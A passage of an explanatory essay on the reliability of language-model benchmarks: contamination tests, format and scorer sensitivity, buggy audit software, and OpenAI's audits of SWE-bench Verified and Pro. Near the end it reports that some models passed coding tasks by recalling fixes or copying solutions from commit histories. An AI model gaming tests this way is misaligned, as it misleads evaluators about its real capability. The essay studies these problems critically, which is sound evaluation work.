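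A gain of 40 points may also be too high. Singh measured the effect by training two copies of a model on opposite halves of a set of new programming tasks. Exposure to a task raised accuracy on it by 3.2 to 10.7 points. These were artificial multiple-choice tasks that nobody could solve without a private fact, so the figures may not carry over to real benchmarks. But if a model has seen 10% of the tasks and gains 10 points on those, the average gap is 1 point and the auditor needs about 37,700 tasks per group. If the model had seen the entire benchmark, about 380 per group would be enough.

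Detectors that use token probabilities can get more information from each task, and in some of Shihab and colleagues' experiments the formula gave a required sample of fewer than 50 tasks. At such small sizes, the calculated number of tasks gave less than the intended 80% power in all nine collections that passed their checks, and the median collection needed about 1.7 times as many. Simulating the actual test gave safer estimates. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which should be much more accurate with thousands of tasks than with dozens.

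All of this requires some texts that the model has certainly seen and similar ones that it hasn't. Shihab and colleagues admit that outsiders can rarely get these for a closed model. They also haven't yet applied their method to the 25-model study, so we don't know whether it would have predicted those failures.

### Reading a positive or a negative result

In the 25-model study, LLM Dataset Inference flagged 23 of 48 exposed cases (48%) and 14 of 96 unexposed ones (15%), so a positive result was about 3.3 times as likely with exposure as without. An auditor who initially put the probability of exposure at 50% should raise it to about 77% after a positive result and lower it to about 38% after a negative one. These figures are approximate, particularly because eight of the 14 false positives came from one dataset, but they suggest that a positive result leaves far more doubt than a p-value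 near zero seems to.

If the comparison passes the validity checks, a positive result supports the claim that the model trained on the suspect material or something very like it. A positive CoDeC result supports only a claim about the kind of text the model trained on. Neither method measures how much the training raised the score. As Singh points out, a model can train on a question without answering it any better, so the effect on the score has to be measured separately.

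A negative result can rule out only exposure large enough for the test to detect. For right-or-wrong answers on 1,319 GSM8K questions and an equally large reference group, the one-sided formula gives a minimum detectable exposure of about 12% of the questions if exposure raises accuracy on the exposed questions by 40 percentage points. If it raises accuracy by 10 points, the minimum is about 47%, so the model could have seen a third of the benchmark without the auditor noticing.

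Comparing several models can make a negative result more informative. Zarzecki and colleagues also tested models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data is not public, and these results are not among the 335. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the GSM8K training questions for the other families but not for Google's Gemma 3, so the researchers infer that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on those questions. The same test flagged them for all three OLMo 2 models that were trained on them, which gives the inference some support. But the test missed more than half of the exposures across the whole study, and only Google's training records could settle the question.

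## Changing the answer format while keeping the task

A model that has never seen the test questions can still get a misleading score if the score depends on the prompt's layout or the required answer format. Researchers have measured effects ranging from 2 points to more than 70, and they disagree about whether the models or the scorers cause them.

### Layout, answer form and extraction

An evaluator can change the format of the question about the baker's rolls, or how its answer is extracted, without changing the arithmetic. The evaluator can change the prompt's layout, for example by putting a semicolon instead of a line break between the worked examples. The evaluator can also ask for the answer as {"answer": 73} in JSON, a data format that other programs can read, instead of as a number after four hash marks. Or the evaluator can leave the prompt alone and change only the extractor.

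Testing a new layout or answer form requires running the model again, because either can change what the model writes, but a new extractor can be applied to stored responses. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) relied on this difference in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On RedSage-Bench, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its responses had to match the reference answer exactly and 80.0% when they only had to begin with that answer. Both scores came from the same responses, so the scoring rule accounts for the whole gap.

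If answers that the extractor can't read count as wrong, the score splits into two parts:

accuracy = parse rate × accuracy among parsed answers.

Suppose the extractor can parse 95% of a model's answers and 80% of those are correct. The score is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The evaluator then asks for JSON, and the parse rate drops to 70%. If 80% of the parsed answers are still correct, the score falls by 20 percentage points, to 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56.

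We can't tell from the formula whether the unread answers were right. If 80% of them were, a person reading every response would give the model 80% under both forms. If the model ran out of tokens before answering, the person would find no answer either, just like the extractor. Accuracy among parsed answers can also be misleading, because those answers may come from easier questions.

Some benchmarks calculate scores using only the answers their software can extract. On one task in CTI-Bench, the extractor could parse only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, so the model scored 100% under the benchmark's rule. It would have scored 0.2% if the other 998 answers had been counted as wrong. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with a standardized prompt and used a language model to judge the answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

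An extractor can find an answer where the model gave none. The benchmark SecEval limits responses to five tokens, but the service through which the researchers ran GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The extractor picked option letters out of the error messages, and the model scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

### One character between the examples

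Sclar and colleagues published the best-known early result on prompt layout in 2023. They found that switching between equivalent formats could change the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, by up to 76 points on tasks from the Super-NaturalInstructions collection. This was the largest change they found, so it is a poor estimate of the usual effect, and the model is now several generations old.

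In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a much smaller change on newer models. They varied only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 characters, including the line break, comma and question mark. The table gives the difference in score between the best and worst characters, in percentage points, on MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks.

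| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |

The effect varies widely between benchmarks, and the larger Llama model is not consistently steadier than the smaller one. On MMLU, the best and worst scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 45.6 points, mostly because of two characters. It scored 33.0% with the question mark and 48.9% with the colon, while its other 28 scores were between 61.0% and 78.6%. The gap between best and worst scores can only grow as researchers try more characters, so it shows how bad an unlucky choice could be, not how much a typical choice matters.

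Su and colleagues write that someone could put any model in the lead by changing this one character, but their tables support this only if different models get different characters. When the three small models all use the same character, Qwen2.5-7B leads on MMLU with 25 of the 30 characters, Gemma-2-9B leads with the other five, and Llama-3.1-8B never leads.

Telling the model which character separates the examples helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on prompts with varied separators did not help. In the comparison run, which used ordinary fine-tuning, that model's MMLU scores differed by only about 1 point across all 30 characters. Su and colleagues give no scores from before the tuning, so the tuning may not be the reason for the small difference, but models evidently don't have to be highly sensitive to the separator.

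The paper seems to have scored the open models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. This leaves nothing to parse, so unreadable answers can't explain the results in the table. Those probabilities aren't available for GPT-4o, so the paper had it write its answers and used a custom extractor after the standard one failed. Some of GPT-4o's 45.6 points may come from extraction.

### The Format Sensitivity Index

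In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured changes in both parse rate and accuracy. Mehta tested four models on seven tasks, including GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, and put each question in five templates, called "wrappers", that differed in the answer format they specified. The formats were a bare answer, a JSON object, labelled fields, labelled fields between explicit markers, and some reasoning followed by an answer. Each model answered 200 questions per task five times under every wrapper, for a total of 140,000 responses.

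Mehta defines two indices for each model and task:

FSI = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy across the wrappers

PSI = highest parse rate − lowest parse rate across the wrappers

In the worked example above, which has two answer forms, the Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is 0.76 − 0.56 = 0.20 and the Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

Wrappers also differ in length, and a longer prompt might change accuracy for reasons unrelated to format. Mehta padded the prompts for each task with spaces until they had the same number of characters. This didn't quite equalize the number of tokens, because models tokenize spaces differently. The longest and shortest versions of a prompt typically differed by 4.1% of the average length. Among the 61% of cases where they differed by no more than 5%, the mean FSI was 0.394, compared with 0.391 overall, so differences in length don't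 explain the results.

| Model | Mean FSI (95% interval) | Mean PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 (0.61 to 0.87) | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 (0.42 to 0.66) | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 (0.09 to 0.38) | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 (0.01 to 0.04) | 0.003 |

Phi-4's accuracy fell to 0.7% when the prompt asked for JSON. The prompt forbade markdown, but 85.3% of the responses opened with markdown code-block markers. The extractor could read only 2.8% of the answers. An extractor that skipped the opening markers would probably have recovered many more.

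Qwen-2.5-72B was almost unaffected. Its FSI may be mostly noise, since the highest of five noisy scores exceeds the lowest even when the true scores are equal. The model is also by far the largest of the four, and each comes from a different family, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

Mehta reports that parse rate strongly predicts accuracy, with a slope of 0.82 after controlling for model, task and wrapper. Much of this follows from the scoring, because if unparsed answers count as wrong and about 82% of parsed answers are right, each extra point of parse rate adds about 0.82 points of accuracy. The finding confirms that parse failures were common in this test but adds no other information about the models.

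Mehta also capped responses at 24 tokens, which leaves very little room for a wrapper that asks for reasoning, or for the arithmetic in GSM8K. The index therefore partly measures how well each wrapper suits a short limit.

### Flaw or artefact

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring and that the models are fairly steady. They tested four small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). For each of six datasets, they used 12 prompt templates that differ in wording, option labels and how they ask for the answer. They compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response and decided whether the response matched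 the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points with the judge, but twelve scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so 17 may be a misprint for 1.7.) The low of 25% is what guessing would get on questions with four options. A change of template can hardly have erased Gemma-2-9B's knowledge of science, so the usual scoring was clearly at fault for that result.

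The models' ranking also became more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of templates. Both columns of the table use the same models.

| Dataset | Usual scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
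| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | none available | 0.81 |

For the three science sets, Hua and colleagues also report judge correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 across all seven models. These correlations are higher partly because the commercial models clearly outperform the small ones, which makes the ranking easier to reproduce. Among the four small models, the ranking on GPQA Diamond still depends heavily on the template.

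The judge replaced different scoring methods on different datasets. On the three science sets, the usual method compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, as Su and colleagues seem to have done, so there is no written answer to extract. The large improvements there show that these probabilities can be a poor guide to what a model would write. Only NarrativeQA and MATH test the claim about rigid extraction. The rule for NarrativeQA counts overlapping words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the stored answer is "50 years", and the judge made rankings more stable. The rule for MATH recognizes equivalent expressions, and its rankings were already as stable as the judge's. A well-written scoring rule can therefore do the same job without a second model.

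The same explanation may apply to the single-character study, because Su and colleagues did not have the open models write answers for a judge to read. Their results show that the separator changes the probabilities of the options, but not that it changes written answers as much.

Hua and colleagues also had three students hand-mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each dataset under all 12 templates. The students' majority verdicts agreed well with the judge, with a kappa of 0.92 overall and 0.67 on NarrativeQA. But their marks also count against the claim that templates hardly matter, because only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions and 68% of the MATH questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On the remaining questions, the model's answers switched between right and wrong depending on the template, but these changes largely cancelled out in the average accuracy.

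### What a judge hides

One of the 12 templates tells the model to answer in the words "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that writes only "B" has not followed the instruction, but the judge marks it correct if B is the right answer. Whether this removes an artefact or hides a failure depends on what the score is for. In the worked example, a judge might give the model 80% under both answer forms, which is the better measure of its arithmetic. But 56% is the better figure for a company whose software can only read the JSON, because the software can't use the rest of the answers.

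Most knowledge tests are not meant to measure whether a model follows a format. Berriche and colleagues checked the aims of all eight cybersecurity benchmarks, and none included this. I think Hua and colleagues are right that a point lost for a missing phrase on such tests is an artefact. Even for software that needs JSON, a parse failure may overstate the problem, because developers can restrict a model to valid JSON while it writes, an option Mehta didn't test.

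Evaluators can publish the judged accuracy together with the parse rate, so readers see both how much the model knows and how often it follows the format. Keeping the raw responses, as Berriche and colleagues recommend, lets others apply a different scoring rule later.

Judges also make errors, and they may favour models from their own family. Hua and colleagues found no sign of such favouritism on ARC-Challenge, where Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 95.9% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 95.1% with itself as the judge.

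### Images, tools and cybersecurity

A judge can correct errors in how an answer is read, but not the effect of format on which answer the model chooses. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, found evidence that format has this effect in multiple-choice questions about images. They tested seven models on five datasets with 48 formats, combining four kinds of option label (such as A or 1), four ways of punctuating the label and three separators between options. They also rotated the order of the options, so a preference for a certain position can't explain the results. On A-OKVQA, one of the datasets, LLaVA-OV moved from second-last place to first when the format changed, a difference of nearly 50 points.

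Part of the cause is how models divide text into tokens. Some split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the label "A" that the model should return never appears as a separate token in the prompt. In formats where this happened, average accuracy was 43.4 points lower for LLaVA-1.5 and 30.6 points lower for LLaVA-OV. It was slightly higher for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL, which seem able to work with the merged token. Gemma-3 never merges the label and had the steadiest scores in the study.

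Rosenthal and colleagues report that failures to follow instructions don't explain these effects. However, they limited each response to the length of an option label, so a model that began with "The answer is" would have been cut off. They found smaller effects in two newer commercial models. On one dataset, GPT-5.2-nano scored between 57.2% and 61.4% across the 48 formats, and GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8%. The larger model scored higher under every format.

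Models that use tools can be sensitive to wording in another way, because the wording may affect whether they use a tool at all. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open models questions about molecules, graphs (networks of linked points), music, tables and mathematics, each in five wordings. They measured how far the gap between two models moves:

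spread = largest value of (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) − smallest value,

taken over the five wordings.

They first changed how the scorer reads answers from models without tools. Reading the model's choice after a line marked "ANSWER:", instead of from the first token of the response, cut the median spread on graph questions from 0.25 to 0.05. This fits Hua and colleagues' view that scoring creates much of the apparent sensitivity. The same change made almost no difference on molecule and music questions.

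In a further test, tools were available. One molecule question asks for the number of heavy atoms, which a program can count exactly. Qwen3-8B called the program under four of five wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. When the prompt already contained the program's result, the model answered correctly under all five.

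The accuracy of a tool-using model splits up much as the parse rate splits a score:

accuracy = c × (accuracy with a call) + (1 − c) × (accuracy without a call),

where c is the share of questions on which the model calls a tool. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time with a call and 45% without. If a new wording cuts c from 100% to 60%, its accuracy falls from 98% to 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 77%. In the molecule tests, the median spread was 0.17 when models decided for themselves whether to call, and 0.02 when the prompt contained the result. Four of the 15 pairs of models changed places depending on the wording.

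The wording that asked for the answer alone tended to reduce tool calls the most. For Llama-3.1-8B on graph questions, the share of questions with a tool call varied by 69 percentage points between wordings, but by 9 when the researchers removed the instructions about answer format. A model that skips the tool after reading "answer alone" may be taking the instruction literally, but its answer is still wrong, and no judge could recover a right one from it.

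Sensitivity to wording also depended on how the models called tools. Compared with using no tools, plain-text calls increased it in 10 of 12 molecule comparisons, while calls in the models' built-in format increased it in none. Some sensitivity remained in tables and mathematics, where the tools return only intermediate results. Except for music, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski only included domains where an early test had shown some sensitivity, so we can't infer from their results how common the problem is.

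In cybersecurity, Berriche and colleagues reran all eight benchmarks with one standardized set-up, keeping the questions and correct answers. Nine of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4, moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On the cybersecurity part of MMLU, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so models that ranked high in one tended to rank low in the other. Because the new set-up changed prompts, token limits and answer extraction together, these shifts can't be attributed to any one of them.

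### When the audit's own software is wrong

Most of the experiments above are perturbation audits, in which researchers edit a prompt and check whether the score changes when it shouldn't. The software used for these audits can also have bugs. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the bugs in their own audit of five safety benchmarks with two small open models.

They made surface edits, such as changes to spacing or wording, and edits to the meaning, such as turning a toxic statement into a harmless one. They then calculated a ratio for each model and benchmark:

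ratio = change in score after edits to the meaning / largest change after surface edits.

A high ratio should mean the model responds more to content than to presentation. They keep the denominator at or above 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. They sort the failures they found into five classes.

One edit changed the labels of the answer options, but the code that built the scored prompt ignored it. As a result, the "edited" prompt was always identical to the original on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ. An audit like this would find the model perfectly robust to relabeling, even though the labels in the prompt had not changed.

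**Extraction failures.** On TruthfulQA, the extractor could parse only 44% of one model's answers, and the software counted the rest as wrong. Edits that changed the model's writing style also changed how many answers the extractor could parse, so the measured sensitivity came largely from the extractor.

**Scoring can depart from the benchmark's rules.** CrowS-Pairs tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. The software stored the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness when it meant the model almost always preferred the stereotype. On ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic text, the scorer searched for two answer words among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither was there, and the scorer used a default answer. Surface edits then appeared to have no effect, while edits to the meaning changed the score by 0.2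 only because the correct answers had changed. The ratio would be 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, which looks impressive even though the score barely depended on the model's output. Li and colleagues had introduced this bug while fixing another one.

An auditor who resamples the questions to estimate uncertainty has to keep each question together with its edited versions. An early version of the software sampled them separately, which made the error bars unreliable. Li and colleagues have no direct before-and-after comparison for this fault, so the evidence for the size of its effect is weak.

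BBQ tests social bias, and a fair model should give the same answer when the question mentions a different group of people. A ratio of zero could therefore mean either that the model is fair or that the test isn't working. On TruthfulQA, a ratio of zero would be a bad sign, because an edit to the meaning should change the answer.

Li and colleagues propose six checks before anyone relies on such an audit.

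| Check | Requirement | Status in their audit |
|---|---|---|
| Edits reach the scorer | Fewer than 20% of edits leave the scored prompt unchanged, and text extractors read at least 95% of answers | Partly in place |
| Better than guessing | The score before editing beats a trivial baseline by two standard errors | In place |
| Measurable surface effect | Surface edits change the score by at least 0.02 | In place |
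| Paired uncertainty | Resampling keeps each question with its edited versions | In place |
| Expected response | The auditor states whether edits to the meaning should change the answer | Proposed |
| Safe repairs | Every fix comes with a look at the scorer's raw output and a test that would have caught the bug | Proposed |

The third check would have rejected the ToxiGen result, since surface edits had no measured effect there. It would also reject the result for a model that really is unaffected by surface edits, even though that is the best outcome a format audit can have.

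None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six checks. Three were ineligible because the edits or the ratio didn't suit the benchmark, three used unvalidated scorers, and two failed a numerical check. The remaining two, both on TruthfulQA, passed every check in place, but Li and colleagues call them exploratory because the last two checks were only proposals. No combination could therefore have passed all six, so the result isn't evidence against the benchmarks. The study covered only two models and one team's code, so it also can't show how common such bugs are elsewhere.

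Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a record of every bug they find, including the wrong number it produced and how much the fix changed that number. Phi-4's parse rate under JSON was 2.8%, far below the 95% threshold they set for text extractors, so by this standard its collapse in Mehta's study reflects the extractor at least as much as the model.

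## A developer auditing the coding tests it reports

Between August 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI published a cleaned-up coding benchmark, stopped using it, recommended a replacement and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI promotes its models with scores on such benchmarks, so it has a stake in the results of its audits.

### From a bug fix to a graded task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the change that programmers made to resolve it. That change contains their fix, known as the gold patch, and the tests they wrote for it.

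The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two kinds of test that then decide the result. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether the model fixed the problem. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether the model broke anything else. The model must pass every test of both kinds to get credit for the task.

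The programmers wrote these tests to check a particular fix, and they sometimes settled details in discussions that the model can't see. In a task from the machine learning library scikit-learn, the issue describes code that ignores an option called `copy`. The test requires the exact wording the programmers had agreed on for a warning that the option will be removed.

To weed out such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how unfair the tests were, and OpenAI removed any task that at least one of them rated 2 or 3 on either scale. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the roughly 540 that remained, OpenAI picked 500, including as many of the longer ones as it could, and called the result SWE-bench Verified.

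GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the old one. Dropping hard tasks would also raise a score, so OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty and found that scores rose within those groups too. It released all of the developers' ratings and warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, which come from public code.

### Tests that fail correct solutions

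Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on February 23, 2026, gives examples of two common flaws in the benchmark.

The first example, pylint-4551, concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. A programmer can write `a: str = None` to declare that `a` should hold text, but the tool ignores the declaration, and the issue asks for the diagram to show the type. The original fix added a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. The issue doesn't mention the name. If a model solves the problem with a function called anything else, the import fails and none of the tests run. OpenAI calls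 such tests "narrow".

The other example, sympy-18199, comes from a mathematics library. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If p divides a exactly, x = 0 is always a solution, but the function missed it. For instance, it should return 0 for a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. The issue describes only this bug, but the programmers resolved it and two other issues in one change, which also made the function work when p is not prime. Their tests cover all three issues, and OpenAI calls such tests "wide". Models often added the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

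### A fault rate among hard tasks

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks (27.6%), choosing those that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs of the benchmark. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every issue they flagged. This second check can catch false alarms, but not faults that all the engineers missed.

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
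|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| All faulty tasks | 82 | 59.4% |

(The task counts follow from the percentages that OpenAI published.)

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks selected for the audit, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. Models often fail tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, so the selection was bound to contain a disproportionate share of them. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is its fault rate only if the 362 tasks outside the selection are all sound. If 5% of those were also faulty, the rate would be about 20%.

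The selection also excludes almost all tasks whose tests are too easy to pass, because models pass them and the tasks never enter the sample. This audit would therefore have missed most of the cases that Zhu and colleagues cite, in which incorrect code passed the tests.

All 82 faulty tasks had passed the 2024 screening, in which a single severe rating would have removed them. So for each task, all three developers who screened it either missed the fault or thought it minor. The new reviewers knew that a strong model had trouble with the task, which probably helped them find faults but may also have made them more inclined to blame the test.

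### What the models recalled

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination. It tested for this by having GPT-5 question OpenAI's own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5 could change its prompts or write the opening words of the model's reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the model revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

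Those examples, one from each developer, are not equally convincing.

Gemini's output is the strongest evidence of contamination. Given only the identifier of a task from the web framework Django, Gemini named the right file and reproduced the fix, which replaces the final `$` with `\Z` in two patterns for checking usernames. A programmer could work out the fix from the issue, but Gemini had not been shown the issue.

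GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of the description of another Django task, which was to avoid a database query when the username is missing. It produced the key line of the fix, which also checks for a missing password. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but the model put the line in the wrong place. Some sites identify users by something else, such as an email address, and in the gold patch Django looks for that value before running the check. The model's version runs the check first, so a login that supplies only an email address and password would fail.

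Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of the astronomy library Astropy word for word, including a comment. The fix deleted those lines, but they had been in Astropy's public code before then, so a model could recite them without having seen the fix. The prompt also described what the fix was meant to stop.

The examples show that models from all three developers had been trained on material close to these tasks, and that at least two could recall part of a fix. They do not show how much this raised the models' scores. OpenAI gives no count of the tasks on which it found strong recall, and a model that produces a fix after up to 15 turns of coaxing may not recall it when it sees only the issue. OpenAI also made no comparison with similar fixes outside the benchmark. When Yang and colleagues made one, their interval for the gap between the two included zero.

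The best evidence that memory affects scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentions the parameter and tentatively dates it to Django 4.1 or 4.2, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the model had information from the release notes. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score (31 of 500 tasks). Some successes may have other explanations, such as a lucky guess at a name or a wrong verdict by the reviewers. But memory may also have helped with tasks whose tests are fair, where its effect can't be distinguished from skill.

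OpenAI concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The evidence it published supports only the weaker claim that nobody can tell how much of a gain comes from that exposure. That was still a good reason to stop comparing leading models on differences of a point or two.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI built this benchmark in much the same way, but with longer tasks from a wider range of projects. In its recall test, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

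Objections came at once, including a post on the forum LessWrong the next day. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, carried out with help from Claude. It found that many tests barely checked the requested feature and that one task could be passed only with wrong code. That task involves an operator that should return "true" when a value is not on a list, but the test expects "false" for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4. The programmers later corrected their mistake, but the benchmark contains the original test.

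OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on July 8, 2026. By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI ran an automated filter over each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and it flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of those 286 tasks followed.

In the agent review, AI agents investigated each flagged task. They could read the project's code, run the tests and study how models had failed. Access to the code matters because a vague instruction is often clear to someone who has seen how the rest of the project is written. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision.

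In the human review, five software engineers looked at each task. They first formed their own opinion from the description, tests and gold patch, and could then consult the automated analysis. Disagreements went to further review.

| Stage | Tasks | Share of the 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 286 | 39.1% |
| Broken according to the agent review | 200 | 27.4% |
| Broken according to the engineers | 249 | 34.1% |
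| Not flagged, so not reviewed further | 445 | 60.9% |

OpenAI does not say how it got from these figures to its estimate of about 30%. The midpoint of the two reviews is 30.7%, so OpenAI probably rounded a value between them.

OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agent review's fault categories in 74% of cases, but it doesn't report how many tasks both reviews called broken. One review called 200 of the 286 flagged tasks broken and the other called 249 broken, so the two lists must share at least 163 tasks (200 + 249 − 286) and can share at most 200. The reviews therefore gave the same verdict, broken or not, on between 57% and 83% of the flagged tasks. OpenAI adds that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, which suggests a figure near the top of that range. But the engineers could see the automated analysis before they settled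 on a label, which may explain some of the agreement.

The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

The 30% is closer to a rate for the whole benchmark than February's 59.4%, because the filter covered every task. But the 30% is calculated as if all 445 unflagged tasks were sound. If a close review found faults in 10% of them, the rate would rise by about 6 percentage points. A random sample of even 50 unflagged tasks would have given a rough estimate of how many faults the filter missed.

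Models can still pass some of the tasks labelled broken. The best model scored 80.3%, which is about 587 tasks, but the agent review left only 531 unbroken. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks or, by the engineers' count, at least 105 of 249. It may have passed some because the tests were too lenient, and others by guessing an unstated detail or remembering the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

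The faults push scores in both directions, so nobody can correct a published score just by adding or subtracting points. OpenAI retracted its recommendation and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models.

### The conflict of interest

OpenAI competes on the tests it audited. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, for example, compares the company's models with Anthropic's and Google's on public benchmarks. A competing company gains when people discount a test on which it does badly. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores, so there may have been a strategic reason to retire SWE-bench Verified. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the July audit appeared in the same week as a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

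The choice of which tasks to review could bias an audit even if every verdict is correct. Suppose models A and B each solve 80 of 100 tasks, and A's developer reviews only the 20 that A failed. It correctly finds that 10 of them are faulty and drops them, which raises A's score to 80/90, or 89%. If B passed five of those 10, its score becomes 75/90, or 83%, and A now leads although the two models were tied. The February audit chose its tasks in this way, from those that were hard for OpenAI's own o3. This did no direct harm because OpenAI didn't publish a new ranking without the faulty tasks, but a "clean" subset built from such an audit would have the same bias. Choosing tasks at random, or from the failures of several developers' models, would avoid it.

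Unlike most outsiders, OpenAI could also read GPT-5.2's reasoning, which is how it noticed `edit_only`, and pay for several engineers per task. It had a legitimate motive as well, because tests that reject correct work make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it uses to judge whether a model is dangerous, draws on tests of how well models can do software work by themselves.

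Some of the findings were also embarrassing for OpenAI. It disowned a benchmark it had helped create, reported contamination in its own model, and admitted that the advice it gave five months earlier was wrong.

Outside evidence supports the general conclusion. Wang and colleagues' AI auditor found faults in SWE-bench Verified too, and human reviewers confirmed nearly all of those they checked. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels that benchmark "Flawed". A commenter on the LessWrong post who had audited all of SWE-bench Pro considered 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's 30%, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

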